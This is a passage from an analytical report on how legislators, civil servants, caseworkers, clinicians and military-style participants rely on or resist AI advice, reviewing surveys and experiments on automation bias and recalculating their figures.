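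Congressional offices also get little training in AI. Aubrey Wilson runs training sessions for them at the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that helps legislatures use technology. Wilson said in an interview, *Can Congress Use AI?* (Tews, 2026), that the chambers' IT departments avoid telling offices how to use the tools because they want each member to decide. Some members have banned AI from their offices, and many staffers have never written a prompt.

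Some offices have written their own, stricter rules. Senator Elissa Slotkin's staff must take AI training and may not use AI to generate final products such as speeches, and the office makes unannounced checks. In another office, the press secretary caught an assistant using AI against office policy. Staff who break such rules have a reason to hide it, so interviews probably understate AI use in the strictest offices.

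### Chatbot drafts and the lawyers who correct them

Members of the House usually send their proposals to the Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose nonpartisan lawyers turn them into statutory text. In August 2026, Politico reported that congressional staff and outside groups were sending these lawyers bills written by chatbots. According to Stan (2026), in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*, Politico's reporter interviewed eight current and former officials who have worked with the office.

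An anonymous technology adviser to the office told Politico that its lawyers spend more time fixing AI-drafted legislation than they would need to write it from scratch. Stan's headline states this as fact, but it is one person's impression. It is plausible, since a lawyer who corrects a draft must first work out what the sponsor wanted. Four staffers who help draft legislation also told Politico that AI use was becoming routine in the House.

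TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) quotes an example of what chatbots miss from Wade Ballou, who led the office from 2016 to 2024. A drafter has to decide whether a benefit should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant, and the choice can change the policy a great deal. A $1,000 credit cuts a person's tax bill by $1,000 if they owe that much, while a $1,000 deduction saves someone who pays tax at 22% only $220. A member who asked for "$1,000 of help with childcare" could receive a fluent bill containing either one, and would need to know the difference to spot a mistake.

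Gizmodo's coverage of the story noted below the headline that requests for legislation had risen 72%. The figure comes from Burke (2025), *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, which reports 3,271 requests in the first 60 days of the previous Congress and 5,623 in the same period of the Congress that began in 2025. Burke did not attribute the increase to AI, and mentioned AI only as something the office was studying.

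The longer trend makes AI even less likely to be the main cause. Members introduced 6,536 bills in the 2015–16 Congress, 9,709 in 2021–22 and 10,564 in 2023–24. ChatGPT appeared in late November 2022, so about four fifths of the growth came before it could have had a noticeable effect. AI may have added to the workload since then, but nobody has published a count of the drafts it produced.

Burke's testimony about the office's "formatting only" track is more relevant to automation bias. The office had created the track to reduce its backlog, and it lets a client who already has text get it formatted without any legal review. Burke did not connect the track with AI, but a legislator's office could use it to introduce a chatbot-written bill that no drafting lawyer had examined. The bill would still face scrutiny if it went any further, and most introduced bills never become law.

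Congress had problems with unvetted text before AI. TaxProf Blog describes how the House tax committee used to agree on a policy before specialists drafted the text. In the mid-1990s, the committee began requiring legislative text before it met to settle a bill, and more of that text came from outside groups. A lobbyist's draft can contain errors or clauses that favour the lobbyist's clients. AI makes unvetted drafts available to anyone, including aides who know too little about the subject to judge them. Burke's lawyers have traditionally taught staff how to judge a bill by drafting it with them, but according to the testimony, heavy workloads leave too little time for this.

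The Congressional Research Service, which provides Congress with nonpartisan analysis, had six AI models summarise about 1,000 bills over two years. Its director told a House committee in June 2026 that fewer than 3% of the summaries met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026).

A summary could fail for being clumsy or incomplete as well as for being false, so the figure does not mean that 97% of the summaries would have misled a reader. Models also improved a great deal over those two years, and a single figure for all six hides any progress. The service was asking for $1.6 million a year for better models and AI staff, and it plans to test ChatGPT, Claude and others next. Still, the result is a warning to offices that use general chatbots for summaries without any comparable check. One member reported asking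 a chatbot whether AI should replace the service and getting the answer "probably not". Another responded that policymakers should not have a false sense of security about AI's accuracy.

### Legislators with less time and fewer staff

State legislators often have fewer people to check AI output. South Dakota lawmakers have no full-time staff, and Amber Hulse, a state senator there, told the Post about using AI for almost everything, including policy research and writing legislation.

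Several Kansas lawmakers told reporters that they use chatbots to summarise bills before a hearing or vote, or to get quick background on unfamiliar issues, according to KMUW's *Some Kansas lawmakers use AI chatbots in the Statehouse*. Representative Nick Hoheisel pastes language from a bill into a chatbot and asks which other states have it in their laws. He has caught chatbots inventing information, especially about case law, and urges colleagues to check their work two or three times. The legislature has no guidelines on chatbot use.

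The lawmakers have little time to follow that advice. In February 2026, the Kansas House voted on 113 bills in two days. Even if members had spent ten hours each day on nothing else, they would have had less than 11 minutes per bill. Representative Stephanie Sawyer Clayton, who reads the testimony personally and refuses to use chatbots, thinks the pace leaves many colleagues no choice but to use them. An imperfect AI summary may help a member who would otherwise have only the party's recommendation, but it could mislead one who would otherwise have asked legislative staff.

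Altaf Uddin, the Kansas legislature's chief information technology officer, accepts using chatbots for quick research but not for drafting, because adding or dropping the word "not" can reverse what a bill does. A chatbot can make the same error in a summary.

Companies also sell AI tools for legislative work. Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* reports that FiscalNote's PolicyNote tracks bills, helps draft legislation and predicts whether bills will pass. The company claims to have clients in all three branches of the US federal government. A prediction that a bill will fail could discourage a member from spending time on it, which might make the bill more likely to fail.

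In August 2025 Ulf Kristersson, then prime minister of Sweden, told the newspaper Dagens Industri that he often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion. He said he asked them what others had done and whether the government should think the complete opposite. Critics objected that Swedes had not voted for ChatGPT. Consulting a chatbot is safer after forming one's own view, but it is unclear from Kristersson's remark whether he usually did so, or how often the answers changed his mind.

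### How common the use is

In the largest recent survey of American policymakers, the consulting firm Penta Group questioned 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and federal agencies. *AI use surges among policymakers* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that 27% said in 2026 that AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% a year earlier. That put AI level with experts and web searches. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to use AI daily (69% to 57%) and less likely to avoid it entirely (5% to 13%).

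Far more respondents used AI every day than said it informed their views. Many may use it only for emails and formatting. Others may not notice its influence, since someone who reads an AI summary of a report may remember the report as the source. The survey results are consistent with both explanations. Respondents included aides and agency officials as well as members of Congress, so 27% is not an estimate for legislators. The response rate is also unknown, so it is hard to tell whether people interested in AI were more likely to answer.

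Estimates from individual offices depend on who gives them. A former AI specialist in one House office told the Washington Examiner that about two thirds of the staffers there had a ChatGPT account and used it daily, but an office that employs an AI specialist is not typical. Many people in Wilson's training sessions have never opened a chatbot.

Spending records don't depend on self-reports, but they miss much of the use. POPVOX's *Expenditure trend scan* found that House offices spent about $71,000 on identifiable AI tools in the first three months of 2026, 3.5 times as much as a year earlier. That total excludes free and personal accounts. It also has no entry for Copilot, although the House bought 6,000 licences and about half are in use. POPVOX found no reliable record of spending on Gemini either.

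In *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Decker looked for AI-written text in the Congressional Record and all proposed bills since 2023, using Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Members seem to rely on AI most for text with little effect on policy. Pangram classed about 3% of floor speeches as largely AI-written, but 26% of "extensions of remarks", the part of the record where members insert congratulations and commentary they never delivered aloud.

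Decker found no sign that AI use had changed the political content of substantive bills or the number that members introduced, and concluded that there was no need yet to worry about AI degrading Congress. The evidence is too narrow to support that conclusion, because a detector cannot find a chatbot's influence on a vote, or on a speech that an aide wrote after reading the chatbot's summary. A POPVOX Foundation employee commented that bill counts also don't capture effects on oversight, help for constituents or the quality of legislation. Decker presents the work as a first pass and has already withdrawn a finding that staffers carry their AI habits from office to office.

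### The experiment with Italian policymakers

A discrete choice experiment makes people choose between options that differ in several ways at once. This reveals what they would give up to avoid AI, which surveys asking whether they trust it don't. *Policymaker Preferences for Scientific Evidence Synthesis* is the plan for one such experiment, which Bazzoli (2025) registered on behalf of a team at FBK-IRVAPP, an Italian institute that evaluates public policies.

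Participants imagined that they had three months to develop a policy proposal on an important issue in their field. They had a fixed budget, and could spend part of it on a synthesis, a document that summarises the scientific evidence. Each person made eight choices between two syntheses, which always differed in how they would be produced. Cost and delivery time varied at random within these ranges:

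| How the synthesis is produced | Delivery time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Experts write it | 2 weeks, 1 month or 2 months | €1,000 to €4,000 |
| AI writes it | 1 day, 1 week or 2 weeks | €250 to €2,000 |
| AI writes it and experts review it | 1 week, 2 weeks or 1 month | €500 to €3,000 |

The overlapping ranges let researchers separate the appeal of a production method from the appeal of a low price or quick delivery. A common way to do so is to give each option a score:

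score = value of the method − (a × cost) − (b × delivery time)

The greater the difference between two scores, the more likely people are to choose the higher one. The researchers estimate the value of each method and the weights a and b that best fit people's choices.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that expert review adds 0.6 to the score of an AI synthesis and each extra €1,000 subtracts 0.4. In the usual model, these policymakers would choose the reviewed version over an unreviewed one with the same price and speed with probability 1 / (1 + e^−0.6), or about 65%. The review is worth 0.6 / 0.4 × €1,000 = €1,500 to them, because at that extra price they would be equally likely to choose either version.

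The team also randomly assigned participants to read one of two descriptions of the AI, so any difference between the groups should come from the description. One group read that the AI was a standard general-purpose model. The other read that developers had validated the model for summarising scientific studies by comparing its output with that of human experts to check its accuracy and reliability.

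Burlacu reports in *GenAI* that the 813 policymakers studied strongly disliked syntheses that AI produced alone, even after accounting for savings in money and time. They preferred AI syntheses reviewed by experts both to these and to syntheses that experts wrote themselves at the same cost and speed. Describing the model as validated made the policymakers more willing to accept AI and strengthened their preference for expert review. The effects varied with their attitudes towards AI, but not with their gender or institutional role. The published abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so it doesn't show how much extra the policymakers would have paid for expert review.

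The finding on institutional role is useful here because the team had planned to compare political with administrative officials. It suggests that elected politicians did not differ greatly from career officials, although the study could have missed a real difference if either group was small.

The experiment cannot establish whether the dislike of unreviewed AI is algorithm aversion, because participants never saw a synthesis or learned how accurate each method was. If they believed that AI working alone made more mistakes, choosing another method was sensible. Whether that belief was correct depends on the model. The effect of validation could also be good or bad, because participants heard only that someone had tested the model, not its error rate. People should trust a model more after it passes a demanding test, but a vendor could make the same claim after a weak one, and buyers might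 then overrate the system's accuracy.

The sample may not represent Italian policymakers as a whole. The team planned to contact 13,000 people and hoped that 8–10% would respond. If it contacted them all, the 813 participants represent a response rate of about 6%. People who already use scientific evidence may have been more willing to answer a survey about it, and they may also care more about expert review.

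### Why practice differs from stated preferences

The Italian participants wanted experts to review AI's work, while some congressional offices appear to send out chatbot text without much review. The difference is partly due to the people involved and their tasks. Commissioning a study for a major proposal calls for more care than describing one of several hundred amendments, and people may give researchers the answers that sound responsible.

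The fastest synthesis in the experiment took a day and the cheapest cost €250, while an aide can get a chatbot's answer within minutes for almost nothing. Someone who would pay €1,500 for expert review in a hypothetical project might still skip it when a vote is an hour away.

When a House aide sends a chatbot's bill to the Legislative Counsel for full legal review, though, experts check AI's work, as the Italians preferred. But the Italians had to pay for review from their imaginary budgets, whereas a House office doesn't pay for the lawyers' time. The office therefore has little reason to remove errors first, which leaves the lawyers less time for everyone else's bills. Their review also becomes less dependable as the workload grows. An aide may assume that the lawyers will catch a mistake in the policy when they have checked only the wording.

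Journalists are more likely to hear about bad drafts than good ones, because lawyers have little reason to complain about a chatbot's draft that an aide has corrected thoroughly. Even a bad draft is weak evidence of overreliance. If the lawyers find ten errors in a bill, the aide may have accepted everything the chatbot wrote, or may have fixed thirty errors and missed ten. The aide might also have made more errors without AI. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need the chatbot's original output, the version the aide submitted, and drafts that similar aides wrote without AI.

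## Experiments with civil servants, caseworkers and clinicians

In a controlled experiment, researchers know which advice was wrong and how similar people decide without it. Interviews and spending records rarely show either. In one experiment, Dutch civil servants were less likely to follow advice from an algorithm than advice from human experts. Caseworkers and doctors, however, gave many more wrong answers when researchers showed them wrong AI advice.

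### Dutch officials and a teacher's contract

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three online experiments in the Netherlands. Participants acted as board members of a high school that had three teachers on trial contracts and could keep only two. For each teacher, they saw a short written review from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. About half read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and the rest that human consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate.

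The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, always had a positive or mixed review, while the teacher with the negative review scored 6 or 8. So anyone who dismissed the teacher with the 4 followed the score rather than the review. The table shows how many did.

| Study | Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the human experts' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 members of the public | 11.5% | 11.9% |
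| 2 | 904 members of the public | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 3 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The small differences in the first two studies could easily be due to chance. With both studies combined, the odds of following the score were 1.07 times as high when it came from the algorithm as when it came from human experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.77 to 1.48. Since 10.5% followed the human experts, that interval corresponds to between about 8% and 15% following the algorithm. The results are consistent with a modest preference for the algorithm, but not a large one. Among the civil servants, the odds of following the algorithm were about half those of following the experts, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006).

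In every group, between 77% and 89% of participants dismissed the teacher with the worst review. Nothing in the task established whether the review or the score was the better guide, so this was not necessarily good judgment. If the score was 95% accurate, many of these participants may have shown algorithm aversion.

Some of the civil servants who appeared to follow the algorithm may also have chosen carelessly. Among those who saw its scores, 6.0% dismissed the third teacher, who had neither the lowest score nor the worst review, compared with 4.8% who followed the algorithm.

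Dutch school boards include parents and other volunteers, so members of the public were reasonable stand-ins for real board members. They also resemble local councillors, who vote on staff reports without specialist training. But the experiments took place in 2020 and early 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Only 21% of the people who saw the algorithm's scores in the first two studies knew that public bodies used algorithms. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that officials may defer more to algorithms once they have worked with ones that perform well.

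### Why equal deference can still be too much

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc define automation bias as trusting and following an algorithm more than a human adviser when the same evidence contradicts both. A ministry could use their comparison to judge whether replacing its consultants with an algorithm would make officials more deferential, but not whether officials rely on the algorithm too much.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's definition of automation bias compares how often people follow the same advice from an algorithm and from a human. Suppose 60 of 100 legislators accept a wrong cost estimate from an AI system, and 60 of another 100 accept the same estimate from a consultant. By this definition there is no automation bias, although 60 legislators accepted the AI system's mistake. Legislators who follow an algorithm more often than a consultant because it has been right more often are behaving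 sensibly, but the definition can also count this as bias.

Comparing the effects of correct and wrong advice avoids both problems. Suppose 70% of legislators estimate the cost correctly without help, 90% do so after correct advice and 35% after wrong advice. The drop from 70% to 35% is the harm done by wrong advice, whoever gave it.

In the Dutch experiments, only about one participant in ten followed either source, so the comparison probably hid little overreliance. But participants saw the contradictory review right next to the score, so the experiments did not test whether they would fail to look for contrary evidence, which is also part of automation bias. An aide who had to find the contradiction in a 300-page bill might behave differently.

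### Advice that fits a stereotype

The second and third studies also tested selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype or prior belief. For about half of the participants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc changed the lowest-scoring teacher's surname from a typical Dutch one to El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. They compared how often participants of Dutch descent dismissed that teacher under each surname.

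| Study and source of the score | Teacher with a Dutch name | Teacher with a Moroccan name |
|---|---|---|
| Study 2, algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Study 2, human experts | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Study 3, algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Study 3, human experts | 10.7% | 7.1% |

In study 2, 12.3% of participants followed a low score for the teacher with the Moroccan name and 8.6% for the teacher with the Dutch name. The evidence for a real difference is modest. By the usual two-sided test, a gap this large would occur about 8% of the time if names made no difference (p = 0.083). Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had predicted the direction, so they also report a one-sided test, which halves the p-value.

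Almost the whole gap came from participants who saw the human experts' scores, although the researchers had expected an algorithm to make selective adherence worse by giving people an objective-looking excuse for prejudice. The difference between the two sources could be chance (p = 0.147), so the study does not show that algorithms reduce the problem. But the gap of one percentage point among participants who saw the algorithm's scores is also very weak evidence that selective adherence persists with algorithmic advice.

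Legislators have strong beliefs about policy and might accept an AI forecast more readily when it supports their party's position. These experiments tested only an ethnic stereotype, so they provide little evidence about partisan beliefs.

### Whether a scandal made the civil servants wary

The civil servants followed low scores less often for the teacher with the Moroccan name, the reverse of study 2. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute both this and the civil servants' reluctance to follow the algorithm to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a tax authority algorithm had helped single out families of foreign descent for fraud checks. The government had resigned over the scandal a few weeks before the survey, and a third of the civil servants mentioned it when asked for an example of public bodies using algorithms.

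Alon-Barkat and Busuioc looked separately at the 498 officials who had not known that public bodies used algorithms. Of these, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the human experts, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.431). The researchers take this as a sign that the scandal caused the reluctance among the rest.

The test is weaker than it looks because a small group is less likely to produce a significant result even if its members behave like everyone else. If about half of the 498 saw each kind of score, the figures for the remaining officials must have been roughly 3.5% for the algorithm and 8.5% for the experts. The gap was then about 5 points among officials who knew about public algorithms and 2 points among those who did not. With so few people following either source, chance could also explain the difference between these gaps. Officials who knew about algorithms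 may also have been more sceptical of them before the scandal.

Officials were also less likely to follow the human experts' low score when the teacher had a Moroccan name. Distrust of algorithms cannot explain this result, but the scandal helps to explain it, because it may have made officials more alert to discrimination. They might equally have wanted to appear fair in a survey by a panel with government ties. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal is the more plausible explanation, but they have no survey of officials from before the scandal that could settle the matter.

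### Caseworkers with chatbots of known accuracy

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) compared right advice, wrong advice and no advice. The participants were 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits who help people apply for US government food assistance. These caseworkers often deal with a dozen or more programmes and cannot be experts in all of them, like legislative aides who cover several policy areas.

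The team first built a benchmark of 770 multiple-choice questions, based on federal records of common mistakes in food-assistance cases. One is about how to treat a cash gift from a relative, which counts as income. GPT-4 drafted the questions, and professional auditors of such cases revised them. At least two auditors confirmed each answer.

Each caseworker answered 45 questions without a manual or search engine. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question. The researchers collected right and wrong suggestions from language models in advance, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy at ten levels between 53% and 100%.

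The control group answered 49% of the questions correctly. The average was 57% with chatbots that were 53–73% accurate, 73% with chatbots that were 80–93% accurate, and 76% with chatbots that were at least 96% accurate.

To separate the effects of right and wrong suggestions, Gosciak and colleagues compared answers to the 35 questions for which they had a plausible wrong suggestion. The last column below, calculated from their results, gives the chatbot accuracy at which caseworkers would do equally well with or without suggestions.

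| Questions | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Break-even chatbot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 easy | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| 11 medium | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| 20 hard | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |
| All 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% | 36% |

If q is the share of suggestions that are right, the caseworkers' expected accuracy on all 35 questions is

72.9q + 18.5(1 − q)

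This equals 38 when q = (38 − 18.5) / (72.9 − 18.5), or about 0.36. Gosciak and colleagues also fitted a line relating each caseworker's score on the full test to the chatbot's accuracy, which gives a break-even point of about 48%. This estimate is higher partly because the full test included easier questions, on which caseworkers needed less help. Both estimates are below 53%, the lowest accuracy in the experiment, so both depend on caseworkers treating an even less accurate chatbot the same way.

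The averages combine easy and hard questions, but a chatbot helps much more on the hard ones. A chatbot that was right 85% of the time on both would raise caseworkers' accuracy from 22% to about 60% on hard questions, but only from 75% to 77% on easy ones. Nava, a company that worked with the researchers, built a real chatbot for these caseworkers that scored 85% on the multiple-choice questions. It scored 76% when the researchers posed some of the questions in open-ended form, which is below the accuracy a chatbot needs to improve caseworkers' answers to easy questions. The estimate of that threshold comes from only four questions, though, and a real chatbot probably makes fewer mistakes on easy questions than on hard ones.

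The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally harmful. The harm from wrongly telling a family that it cannot get food assistance could outweigh the benefit of several minor corrections.

### When following the chatbot was a bias

On the hard questions, the caseworkers had good reason to accept suggestions, because without help they did about as well as chance and they couldn't look up the answers. The easy questions provide better evidence of automation bias. Three quarters of the control group knew the answers, but only 30% of caseworkers answered correctly after a wrong suggestion, so many of them must have set aside what they knew.

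Caseworkers also rejected good advice. Even when every suggestion was right, they answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau" and expect it to become the larger problem as chatbots improve. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a similar result among doctors. In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 performed strongly by itself.

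The caseworkers could not tell good suggestions from bad ones. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04, and they agreed with poor chatbots about as often as with good ones. Telling them to trust the chatbot more would therefore lead them to accept more bad suggestions, and telling them to trust it less would lead them to reject more good ones.

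### Clinicians who gave up right answers

Clinicians are the best-studied professionals in high-stakes work. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the participants repeated the task with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images had a ten-second time limit.

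Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells needed for a common genetic test. In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI, or about 7%, a participant who had given a correct estimate without AI switched to an incorrect one after seeing an incorrect AI estimate. In 29 assessments, a participant corrected a mistake after seeing a correct AI estimate.

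Although harmful switches outnumbered helpful ones, the AI made participants' estimates more accurate on average. Both can happen because an estimate with a smaller error can still fall on the wrong side of a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 25%, the true figure is 28%, a pathologist first says 40%, and the AI says 6%. If the pathologist moves halfway to the AI's estimate and says 23%, the error shrinks from 12 points to 5, but the answer is now below the threshold. Participants did, on average, give the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own. A legislature could face the same problem if an AI forecast made its deficit estimate more accurate but moved it to the wrong side of the threshold that triggers spending cuts.

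Time pressure did not make harmful switches more common. There were 19 in each set of 280 assessments, with and without a countdown. In these cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with a countdown and 19 points without. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but 19 cases in each group are too few to rule out chance. The evidence is stronger that participants moved further towards the AI's estimates when they had less time.

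No group repeated the task without AI. People often give slightly different answers when they judge the same image twice, so some of the 38 switches might have happened anyway.

Training in AI doesn't seem to be enough to protect doctors from automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which doctors could choose whether to consult a chatbot. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI and then diagnosed six fictitious patients. One group could get error-free suggestions from GPT-4o, and the other could get suggestions with serious errors that the researchers had inserted. About 70% of the participants consulted the chatbot, and the group offered flawed advice had significantly lower diagnostic scores.

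In a newsletter, Patel reports a drop of 14 percentage points from the 84.9% in the group with error-free advice, and wrongly attributes it to "AI exposure". Both groups had access to AI. The trial measured the effect of receiving flawed rather than error-free advice, so it cannot show whether the doctors would have done better without AI.

Wrong advice can be persuasive when it comes with evidence. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors working in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. After each answer, the doctors saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

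In 48 cases, a doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. When the doctor thought that at least one cited source supported the AI's answer, they gave up the right answer in 15 of 23 cases. When they thought that no source supported it, they did so in only 2 of 25. The doctors judged the sources themselves, so part of this difference may be because doctors who already found the AI's answer convincing were more inclined to see support for it. A legislative aide who checks only whether the citations in a chatbot's memo look relevant could make the same mistake.

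People may not make the same errors at work as they do in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics, in which researchers looked for signs that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments. A program did little better than chance at telling the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This is some evidence against wholesale copying, but the notes would also look alike if the chatbot usually suggested what the doctors would have written anyway. The comparison also did not isolate cases in which the chatbot was wrong.

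### Why the rates differ

The reported rates of overreliance range from under 1% to well over half. Much of the variation comes from the choice of denominator. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors gave up 17 right answers when the AI was wrong. That is 2.3% of all 736 decisions, but 35% of the 48 decisions in which it could have happened. The two figures are related as follows:

share of all decisions spoiled = share in which the person is right and the AI wrong × share of those in which the person gives way

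For these doctors, the calculation is 6.5% × 35% = 2.3%.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists adopted a wrong AI answer, and lost accuracy as a result, in 12 of 5,264 observations (0.2%). But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so the pathologists made this mistake in 10% of the cases where it was possible.

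The measured effect of wrong advice also depends on the comparison group. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. This 60-point difference combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice. For the caseworkers, the same difference was 54 points, but wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by only about 20 points compared with no suggestion.

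Dratsch and colleagues also gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system by making its first ten suggestions all correct. Very experienced radiologists were misled less than the others, but they still rated only 45.5% of images correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82.3% when it was right. Rosbach and colleagues likewise found that more experienced participants relied less on AI. The caseworkers' years of experience made little difference, perhaps because few of them specialised in food assistance. Long-serving legislators may therefore be harder to mislead only on subjects they know well.

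People may also follow more wrong advice when it is hard to check. Few of the Dutch participants followed the score when they could easily see that the review contradicted it. Wrong suggestions halved the accuracy of the caseworkers, who could check them only against memory. The tasks differed in many other ways, so this contrast is only suggestive.

In an experiment cited in the International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review of research on AI risks, 2,784 participants reviewed AI-generated annotations. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, and those with more favourable attitudes to AI also corrected fewer. The result for attitudes is harder to interpret because researchers cannot assign attitudes at random, and people who like AI may differ from sceptics in other ways. In a legislature, correcting an AI error can mean rewriting a memo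 or reopening a question that colleagues regard as settled, so aides may let errors stand even after noticing them.

It may also matter whether people answer before they see the advice. The doctors studied by Chanda and colleagues had to answer first, which gave them something to compare with the AI's answer and perhaps a reason to defend their own. The caseworkers saw the question and the suggestion together. The order does not seem to determine whether AI helps on average. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first or second opinion. But the order could still affect how people respond to wrong advice, even if the average results are similar.

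## Experiments on military and crisis decisions

Experiments on the use of force have found both deference to AI and resistance to it. West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice less often than civilians of about the same age. Israeli military personnel were less willing to approve a strike based on intelligence from an AI system than on intelligence from human analysts. But in a small simulation of a nuclear crisis, a false warning from an AI system with a good record more than tripled the share of participants who launched a nuclear strike.

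### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest of these experiments, with 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. They began with five practice rounds, with feedback and no time limit. In each of the next ten rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft.

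In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and was described as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested. Horowitz and Kahn chose at random whether the advice was right, so it was right only about half the time, even when the adviser was supposedly well tested.

They also scored each participant's background in AI from 0 to 1, using quiz questions, experience with programming and AI software, and general familiarity with AI. Their statistical model predicts that people with the weakest background switch after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate rises to 25% as background increases, then falls to 16% for people with the strongest background.

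Horowitz and Kahn interpret this curve to mean that people who know least about AI show slight algorithm aversion, those who know a little show automation bias, and those who know most rely on AI more appropriately. They compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it.

Switching is a poor measure of either bias, though, because it includes switches that correct mistakes as well as those that introduce them. People with the strongest background also switched less than people with the weakest, so the switching rate doesn't justify calling the strongest group well calibrated and the weakest group averse to AI.

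A smaller analysis by Horowitz and Kahn gives better evidence. It covers only participants who had done badly in practice, and only switches that corrected a mistake or created one. Corrections made up about half of these switches among people with little background in AI, and nearly 70% among people with the most. Knowing about AI may have helped the second group judge when to take advice. But it doesn't help people recognise an aircraft's tail, so the difference could also come from general ability or effort.

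The falling end of the curve is based on very few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions correctly. Judging by the published coefficients, the 16% figure appears to be the model's prediction for a score of 1, which nobody reached. For the highest score in the sample, 0.86, the same coefficients give about 19%, almost the same as the figure for people who knew nothing about AI.

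If the rising part of the curve is causal, a short introduction to AI could make legislators defer to it more. But Horowitz and Kahn did not assign anyone to learn about AI, so their result justifies testing how such courses affect reliance but does not yet justify avoiding them.

### The repeat at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 of the 529 cadets they had invited. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison uses the five easier rounds, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer. The shares marked "about" in the table are estimates that assume half of the advice was wrong.

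| Easier rounds with AI advice | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| All rounds | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched after wrong advice | 143 | 20 |
| As a share of all rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| As a share of rounds with wrong advice | about 18% | about 8% |
| Did not switch after right advice | 718 | 229 |
| As a share of all rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| As a share of rounds with right advice | about 90% | about 89% |

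Kahn and colleagues report 9.0% and 3.9% as rates of automation bias, but these figures understate how often wrong advice misled people, because the totals seem to include rounds in which the advice was right. The 702 civilians each played five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions had AI advice, so about 702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560 rounds would have had AI advice, close to the 1,592 in the table.

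Kahn and colleagues' regression excludes rounds in which the advice was correct. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and views of AI, it gives rates of 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets. The cadets did better on both measures, with rates less than half the public's.

The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. Civilians kept their first answer in about 90% of the rounds with correct advice, and Kahn and colleagues counted all of these as rejections. But the rounds were easy, and civilians can hardly have been wrong at first in nine out of ten of them. Many must have been right already and had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues say they analyzed only advice that contradicted the first answer, but their totals look too large to include only those rounds.

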